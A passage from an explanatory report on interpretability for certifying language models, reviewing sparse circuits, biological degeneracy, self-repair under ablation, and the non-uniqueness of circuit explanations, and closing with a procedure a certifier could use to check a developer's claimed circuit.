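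A more direct remedy is to limit the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a duplicate part left fewer connections for the rest of the model.

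They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well with every activation outside the circuit fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

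The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the string must close. This algorithm is close to what a programmer would write. But the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The others could matter on inputs outside the task.

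A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than finding a small circuit alone. Still, the researchers had to merge a few apparently redundant components by hand, and they warn that merging can hide a component's second function.

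Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Certifying a sparse model would still require showing what all its weights do together.

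For existing models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This sharply raised that model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. A proof about the sparse model would apply to the ordinary one only if the certifier could also bound the translation errors.

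## Testing by removal when parts can stand in for one another

Because training tends to leave overlapping parts in a network, a researcher can remove one and see almost no change. Biologists, who faced this problem first, distinguish redundancy, in which several identical parts do the same job, from degeneracy, in which structurally different parts have overlapping functions in some conditions and different functions in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates redundancy with a twin-engine boat and degeneracy with a boat that has sails and oars. Sails and oars can both move the boat, but only the oars work without wind.

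Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, refers readers to a 2001 review by Edelman and Gally for examples at every scale of biology. The classic example is the genetic code, in which most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are specified by several different three-letter DNA codons. These codons aren't always interchangeable. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cite work on bacteria in which a change in the environment made codons for the same amino acid differ in their effect on protein levels. Cells can also process glucose through two chemical pathways that can substitute for each other, although their overall effects differ.

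Geneticists often study a gene by deleting it, but many deletions have little or no visible effect. Whitacre cites evidence, including large deletion studies, that much of this robustness comes from many different genes acting together rather than from spare copies of the deleted gene. Nobody knows how much of it comes from degeneracy in particular.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how widely the parts of a working circuit can vary. A small group of neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. Prinz and colleagues simulated it with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, then ran all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴).

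The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the model circuits, or 20%. Prinz and colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of the cycle and of each burst of firing. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 measurements were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. So very different settings can produce the rhythm, although the seventh synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these circuits.

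Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, uses two of these circuits to show how an experiment can mislead. They produce nearly the same rhythm, but one depends much more on a certain potassium current. A drug that blocks the current could disrupt that circuit and have no effect on the other. An experimenter who averaged over many animals would report a moderate effect, which might not describe any of them. Bernard also cites work in which some animals kept their rhythm as the temperature rose and others lost it, so circuits that match under normal conditions can differ under stress. A later modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested 100 different models with similar outputs so that its results would not depend on one starting circuit.

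### A measure of degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to measure degeneracy in 1999. It uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For a group of parts A and an output O,

MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A,O)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The researcher adds random noise to a group of k parts, calculates how much information the group then gives about the output, and averages this over all groups of that size. If the parts had no overlap, half of them would give half the information on average. Degeneracy is the excess over that share, added up over all group sizes:

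D(X;O) = Σ (k = 1 to n) [ ⟨MI(Xₖ;O)⟩ − (k/n) × MI(X;O) ]

Here X is the whole system of n parts, Xₖ is a group of k parts, and the angle brackets mean an average. Redundancy is the information from all the parts taken singly, minus the information from the whole:

R(X;O) = Σ (j = 1 to n) MI(xⱼ;O) − MI(X;O)

In this example, flicking any of three switches, A, B and C, changes every light it controls. The noise sets each switch in the chosen group at random. The middle columns give the average information, in bits, for each group size.

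| Wiring | One switch | Two switches | Three switches | D | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each switch controls its own light | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three switches control the same light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A controls one light, B controls another, C controls both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the wiring in the last row, no two switches do the same thing, but any two can produce all four patterns of light, so no pattern is lost if any one switch jams. D is 1 for both overlapping systems, so in this example it detects the overlap but doesn't distinguish copies from different parts, while R is higher for the copies.

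Nobody could calculate D exactly for a language model, because there are too many groups to average over. *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) points out that a system of 100 elements already has about 10³⁰ groups. It also notes that R is a single number and doesn't identify the redundant elements.

Kocaoglu and Alexander tested D on simulated gene networks with 10 nodes and found further problems. In networks without noise, cutting connections raised the measured degeneracy, apparently because the isolated nodes stopped changing and were scored as if they were robust. Some individual networks gave negative values, which have no clear meaning. One result useful for ablation is that the overlap was easiest to detect when the noise affected about half of the nodes. Kocaoglu and Alexander suggest that when noise affects fewer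 nodes, many of the original structures still work and hide their substitutes, and when it affects more, it disrupts the substitutes too.

### Three rules and a rival answer

Suppose three rules in a network add 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 2.0.

| Rules removed | Logit of the right answer | Lead over the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.7 | 1.7 |
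| 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.5 and 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The network still answers correctly after any one of the rules is removed, but it answers wrongly after any two are removed. A researcher who removed them one at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that none mattered, even though together they are the whole reason the answer is right. A removal with no effect therefore doesn't show that the part contributed nothing. Ay and Krakauer made a similar distinction for biological networks in 2006, proposing to measure a node's causal contribution separately from the change that follows its removal.

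Measuring the lead instead of the answer solves the problem in this example. Removing a rule lowers the lead by exactly what that rule contributed, so the effects of removing single rules predict the effect of removing a pair. For instance, removing the first two rules lowers the lead by 1.5 + 1.2, from 1.7 to −1.0.

The prediction fails if the remaining parts respond to a removal, and the researcher then has to test combinations. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues kept for each arithmetic operation form 5,118,400 pairs (3,200 × 3,199 / 2), and testing every pair would take that many runs for a single prompt. Testing every group of three would take about 5.5 billion runs.

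### Self-repair in language models

When part of a language model is removed, the remaining parts often change their behaviour in a way that partly makes up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". Attention heads that they called name movers copy the right name to the end of the prompt. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to do the same job.

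Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated, although the word "backup" suggests that they act only after a failure. The backup heads also began to move names when they received the input that normally goes to the name movers. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers usually respond first because they are in earlier layers.

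*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains another part of the repair. Two later heads in GPT-2 Small normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have favoured. Ablating the three name movers left these two heads with less to suppress, so they lowered the correct name's logit by less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They prompted it for facts, such as which sport a named athlete played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

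They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose an input that they might need. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, they ablated the attention module in layer 18, and the one in layer 20 then contributed much more. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. On average, the later layers compensated for only part of the ablation's effect.

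The model's developers had not used dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout trains a model to work without any particular part, so it would have been an obvious explanation for self-repair. The model repaired itself without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the effect in single heads and in ordinary text, using GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models that are now several generations old. They define

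self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. A head's average self-repair is therefore of little use to a certifier concerned with particular inputs.

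### True compensation and side effects

Some of this self-repair involves no response from the other heads or MLPs. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides its final list of numbers by a factor S, which is proportional to the list's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the list smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and whatever remains has more influence. For a head whose output goes straight to this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

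Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, and the self-repair, as defined earlier, is 0.29. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been restored, although every other head and neuron produced the same output as before.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but warn that this number is rough. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to 30%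 of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, so a certifier shouldn't rely on the exact figure.

A certifier can avoid most of this problem at the final step by tracking the right answer's lead over the other candidates. Dividing by a smaller number scales up all the logits together, so it can't change which one is highest, and it turns a lead of 0.5 into only 0.51. However, the model also normalises the list before each earlier layer uses it, and a change in the divisor there can affect what later parts compute.

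A later part that cancels some of what an earlier one adds can also look like self-repair. Suppose one part adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the first part removes both effects, so the logit falls by the net 0.3 they added. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though no other part has made up for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in the last MLP. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't identify these neurons on one prompt and expect them to compensate in the same way on the next.

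Newer work suggests that such cancellation is normal in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what adjacent layers add to the model's running list of numbers. This measure is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added.

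The pattern develops during training. OLMo 7B lacked it 5% of the way through and had it by 21%. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer should therefore also reduce the correction that follows, which would look like self-repair. This effect is likely when researchers ablate arithmetic circuits, because numbers and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections. But the pattern can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads.

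The backup name movers are better evidence of true compensation, since they start doing something they had not been doing on that prompt. It is less clear what layer 20 replaces in the Chinchilla model. McGrath and colleagues note that it might restore only the lost effect on the logits, or it might also supply information that later layers would have taken from layer 18. They say distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several parts together.

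### How to run a removal test

The researcher first has to choose what to put in place of the removed activation, and every choice can mislead.

Setting a part's output to zero may move it far from any value the part normally produces, and it tends to disturb the normalisation more than other replacement values do. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing an attention head's output could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping to predict that token.

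An average can also be unnatural. Bernard imagines an imprecise machine for finding the square root of 4, which returns a number near 2 half the time and near −2 the other half. Its average output is about 0, which it never returns. Similarly, if a neuron is always either strongly active or silent, its average activation falls between the two, at a level the neuron never takes.

Replacing a part's activation with one from another prompt uses a value the part does produce, but that value carries information about the other prompt. If a researcher patches an activation from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", the model may do worse because the new activation adds support for 38, not because the original one is missing. The results also depend on which prompt supplies the value. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each ablation and found large differences between them.

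Even realistic values can put the network in a state that no input would produce, because the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some reported self-repair results only from such states. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation factor at its usual value. If an effect appears with average values but not with values from other prompts, a certifier should treat the question as open.

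Researchers can separate a part's own contribution from the response to its removal by running the ablation twice, once with all later parts held at their normal activations and once with those parts free to change. A third run, in which only the normalisation can change, shows how much of the difference it explains. Holding later parts fixed hides anything the removed part supplies to them, so a neuron that only writes information for later layers, like the indirect heuristics in arithmetic, would appear to do nothing.

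The next step is to remove parts in groups. If ablating layer 18 makes layer 20 contribute more, the researcher should ablate both together. For each sum, Nikankin and colleagues ablated the group of arithmetic neurons labeled with rules that applied to it, which also tested the labels. Without labels, a researcher can ablate random groups, but may need to try many.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses removal to test whether a model's recovery from corrupted input depends on particular attention heads. At each layer, the researchers disable three random groups of four of the eight heads, three random groups of six, and then all eight. If two heads in a layer can replace each other, the chance that at least one group of four includes both is only about 50%. For the groups of six, the chance is about 90%, but disabling six heads leaves only two working, so accuracy might fall for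 many other reasons. Disabling a head also removes only part of it, since the head still gathers information from the text but gives every earlier position equal weight.

Removing a large group of parts can damage a network's performance just because the group is large. For a fair comparison, researchers should also remove other groups of the same size whose parts are about as active on the same prompts.

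Sufficiency tests keep a group of parts and ablate everything else, so they can detect parts that single removals miss. In the three-rule example, it takes two rules to beat the rival's logit of 2.0, and any two are enough, with combined logits of 2.7, 2.5 or 2.2. All three pairs would therefore pass the test. But a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would stop at one pair and leave out the third rule, which also contributes when the network runs normally.

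Ablating everything else can also make a circuit look better than it is. If the circuit includes a part that adds 1.0 but leaves out the neuron that subtracts 0.7, that part will seem to contribute more than three times its net effect in the full network. If the ablation removes parts that support the rival, lowering its logit from 2.0 to 0.9, each of the three rules will seem sufficient by itself.

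### How far the comparison with organisms goes

Neural networks resemble living systems here partly because nobody assigns each part a job. Whitacre argues that engineers usually give each component one function and remove overlaps, which makes cause and effect easier to follow, whereas the parts of evolved systems have several functions that depend on context. In trained networks, too, one neuron can help implement several rules, and the same rule can involve many neurons.

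The comparison with organisms is less useful for explaining why the overlap exists. Organisms suffer injuries and mutations, so natural selection can favour those that keep working when a part fails. A network trained without dropout never loses a part during training, so it gets no direct reward for surviving an ablation. Extra rules can persist just because they lower the loss.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation for self-repair that doesn't require any such reward. If the current state is a rough guess and each layer reduces the error that remains, a later head will correct errors that an earlier one has left. As evidence, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added three times its own output to its input, as if its work were already done. But some basic types of head don't seem to undergo self-repair, so the explanation probably covers only part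 of what models do.

Organisms also compensate by changing themselves. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in which animals with an altered gene for one ion channel, a pore that carries current into or out of a neuron, adjusted the density of other channels. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation test, so any self-repair must come from the computation it already performs. This makes networks much easier to study, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without a part and freeze everything else, which biologists cannot do with a living animal.

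The ability to compensate for damage is useful to an organism because organisms are regularly at risk of injury. A deployed network normally runs with all its parts intact, and its errors occur on inputs where those parts together produce the wrong answer. A certifier therefore shouldn't count self-repair as evidence of reliability. A model that gives the same answer to 86 + 78 after an attention head is removed may still get another sum wrong.

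## Checking whether an explanation is the only one that fits

A circuit that passes every removal and sufficiency test may be one of many that would pass. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. Statisticians use the term for models whose parameters have only one possible value given the data, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies it to explanations of neural networks. The Clock and the Pizza are known as rival explanations of modular addition only because somebody thought of both. Researchers can find out how many explanations fit a network only by listing them all, which is possible only if the network is tiny.

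### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right.

They then worked out what each neuron in those circuits could be computing. A reading assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, and is valid if each neuron's activations can be divided into "true" and "false" in a way that matches its gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

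Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are true, "a or b" is true, while "a without b" and "b without a" are both false. To test a formula, the researcher picks neurons to stand for each step, replaces their activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas on one network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

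These counts include disagreements that don't matter to a certifier, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same formula and differ only in which neurons compute it. But the network also matched two different formulas perfectly, so the test could not show which one the network used.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a unique explanation either. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

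Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation makes good predictions. A certifier can accept this argument when the predictions can be tested directly. The argument is weak when the certifier makes a claim about the mechanism itself, or relies on the mechanism to predict behaviour on untested inputs.

### Different circuits for the same task

GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 connections (edges) between its parts, so nobody can list all its circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead looked for counterexamples to uniqueness. They used the task from the self-repair studies, where the model must answer "Anna" because Tom is giving the book. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit preferred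 the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of the same sizes.

In 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 edges in common. A circuit of just those 11 edges still got over 90% of prompts right, so the edges they shared were important.

A circuit of three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, was right 86.7% of the time. The head, which *Copy Suppression* studied, lowers the logits of words that are already in the text. With the rest of the network switched off, the head has no input directing its attention to particular words, so it probably lowers every name according to how often it appears. The wrong name appears twice and the right one once, so the wrong name would be lowered more. If this is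 correct, the circuit succeeds by a shortcut that is at most a small part of how the whole model answers.

### Circuits that differ only in appearance

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with a copying task. Given A B C D … A B C, where the letters stand for random words, the model should answer D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training text, and added a control that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

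The average overlap between circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across models. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands. Someone comparing only the edges could conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

To check whether the circuits compute different things, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the models with more than 70 million weights, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The researchers call this phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but the tests gave no reliable evidence that they compute different things. A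 smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the rules used different parts, circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is a good control, although copying and recall differ much more than two ways of copying would.

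Even in the main experiment, the circuits weren't always interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. A certifier would still need to know which circuit the developer tested on which words.

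The scoring method also had a large effect on measured accuracy. Suppose an attention head sends its output along 20 edges to later parts of the model, and the circuit includes three of those edges. Edge-level scoring keeps only the three, while source-level scoring keeps all 20 because the head belongs to the circuit. For the core of edges found in all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher with source-level scoring than with edge-level scoring. In Pythia-1.4B, source-level scoring made a core with about 12% accuracy appear to have about 97%.

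Coarse circuits can also hide differences between tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but similar for unrelated tasks, largely because they included the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

### Analysts who reach contradictory conclusions

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale varied the analysis instead of the words. A circuit search requires choosing a search objective, a replacement for ablated activations, a score, a size threshold and several other settings. Mahale took each option from a published implementation and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 Small, using the same name task as Chen and colleagues. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short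 statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator.

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. For the same model and task, the most common statement, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour is spread over many parts of the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, contradicted this by placing the behaviour in a few parts of the late layers.

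Circuit size caused much of the disagreement. After Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, 27.1% of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers (early, middle or late). The figure for random circuits was 38.2%, so the searches did find some real structure.

Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two circuits with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

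κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, so phantom specialisation can't explain the contradictory statements.

### What could reconcile the two results

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
| --- | --- | --- |
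| Task | Copying a word from earlier in the text | Choosing the right name |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 Small |
| Main thing varied | How common the words are | Analysis settings |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 are distinct |
| Edge overlap | 0.37 to 0.79 (averages) | 0.04 (median) |
| Agreement on single prompts | 78% to 93% above 70M | 60.3% |

The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is roughly what chance would produce, so their case depends on the transfer tests. Average accuracy in the four larger Pythia models ran from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 79% of prompts (0.88² + 0.12²). At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. A kappa near zero is also weak evidence of different mechanisms, because circuits that share a mechanism but are missing different supporting edges could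 fail on different prompts.

The two studies also compared circuits of very different quality. Every circuit from the four larger Pythia models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. An accuracy of 51% is no better than guessing between two names, and there is no reason to expect circuits that can barely do the task to agree.

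Differences in size also lower the overlap. More than a quarter of Mahale's circuits had 10,000 edges. Even if such a circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge circuit, the overlap is only 0.1%, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18% of the total. Size can't explain the 4.1% overlap that Chen and colleagues found, since their two circuits were nearly the same size.

How much two circuits overlap may depend most on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tried one search method with two objectives. The overlap between two circuits was as low as 0.064 when they only had to favour the right name, but never below 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the stricter kind of objective, while Mahale combined several. The pattern also fits the finding that tiny networks trained on more tasks had fewer explanations.

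Both main results can therefore be right, because a model may copy words in a single way while analysts using published settings describe its mechanisms in contradictory terms. This explanation is untested, since nobody has run the two designs on the same model and task. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study, but had not run it as of August.

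Some differences between circuits are probably real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of one task can overlap little and have low faithfulness on each other's prompts. A developer can't assume that an unfamiliar circuit is spurious without testing whether it transfers to the other variants' prompts.

### Every subset of a group of neurons

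Researchers also use groups of neurons to explain a model's behavior. The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of only 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

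For the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", Yavuz patched in activations from the simpler question of who the main character is, which made the models prefer the answer "Simba". Patching four of the 12 neurons was enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For some questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the preferred answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer in Qwen, 7 of 8 in Gemma and 7 of 10 in Llama.

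Such separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, but simple arithmetic predicts the same pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2.2, any five neurons reverse it, so the group contains two separate sets that work. If the lead is 4.2, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. A group can therefore look unique on one question and replaceable on another, even if its neurons do the same thing on both.

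Yavuz also found a weakness in the usual control, which is to zero random neurons. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across the questions, so there was no sign that these neurons carried information about any particular capital. A certifier should ask for this second control whenever a developer claims that neurons represent something specific.

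### Comparing two networks without naming their method

Sometimes a certifier only needs to know whether two networks work the same way, for example to apply an analysis of a small model to a larger one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposes a test for this that doesn't require describing how either network works.

They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation between them. Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If a network is closer to its own variant s times in n rounds, the score is

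congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks use the same method, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on six handwritten methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Pairs of networks that used the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 between the four methods based on sorting, but only 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. On the task with names, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

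But to make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts didn't matter, and they took this from published circuits. Since Chen and colleagues found many circuits for this task in GPT-2, another choice of circuit might change the score. A high score also doesn't show that the shared method is correct.

### What a company might have to file

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether an explanation is stable enough to give a regulator. Let π* be the share of reasonable settings that produce the commonest claim. The claim passes at tolerance α if

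π* ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.2, at least 80% of the settings must produce the same claim. Mahale measured 41%, and even the vaguest statement in the study, which had only two possible values, reached 73%.

The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct. But it measures agreement, and analysts can agree on a claim that is wrong or uninformative. All 2,692 settings that gave circuits of 5,000 or more edges produced the same statement, probably because circuits that large include almost every part of the model. A company could pass by declaring only those settings. Mahale would require a citation for each option, which limits this kind of selection but doesn't prevent it.

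The proposal is aimed at the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex 4*, this documentation must cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the main design choices. It doesn't have to include a circuit, and a provider might meet the requirement without looking inside the network. Mahale's result matters legally only if a provider uses a circuit to explain how its system reaches decisions.

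These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

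### A procedure for checking uniqueness

Suppose a developer submits a circuit and states that it is how a network adds two-digit numbers. A certifier could ask for five things:

1. Repeat the extraction with new prompts and keep the edges that appear in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion weights or more. This is expensive, since their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time.
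2. Vary the search objective, the ablation, the score and the circuit size. Set a minimum accuracy in advance, and report how many settings failed to produce a circuit that met it.
3. Score each circuit with only its own edges intact.
4. Test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. For addition, that could mean testing a circuit found on sums without a carry on sums that need one. Correct any figure for agreement on single prompts for chance.
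5. Report the full range of accuracies and every description that the settings produced, with the share of settings behind each. If 60% of them point to a circuit that carries digits and 40% to one that combines range rules, the certificate should include both figures and should not assert that the network carries.

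## Predicting failure on inputs unlike the training data

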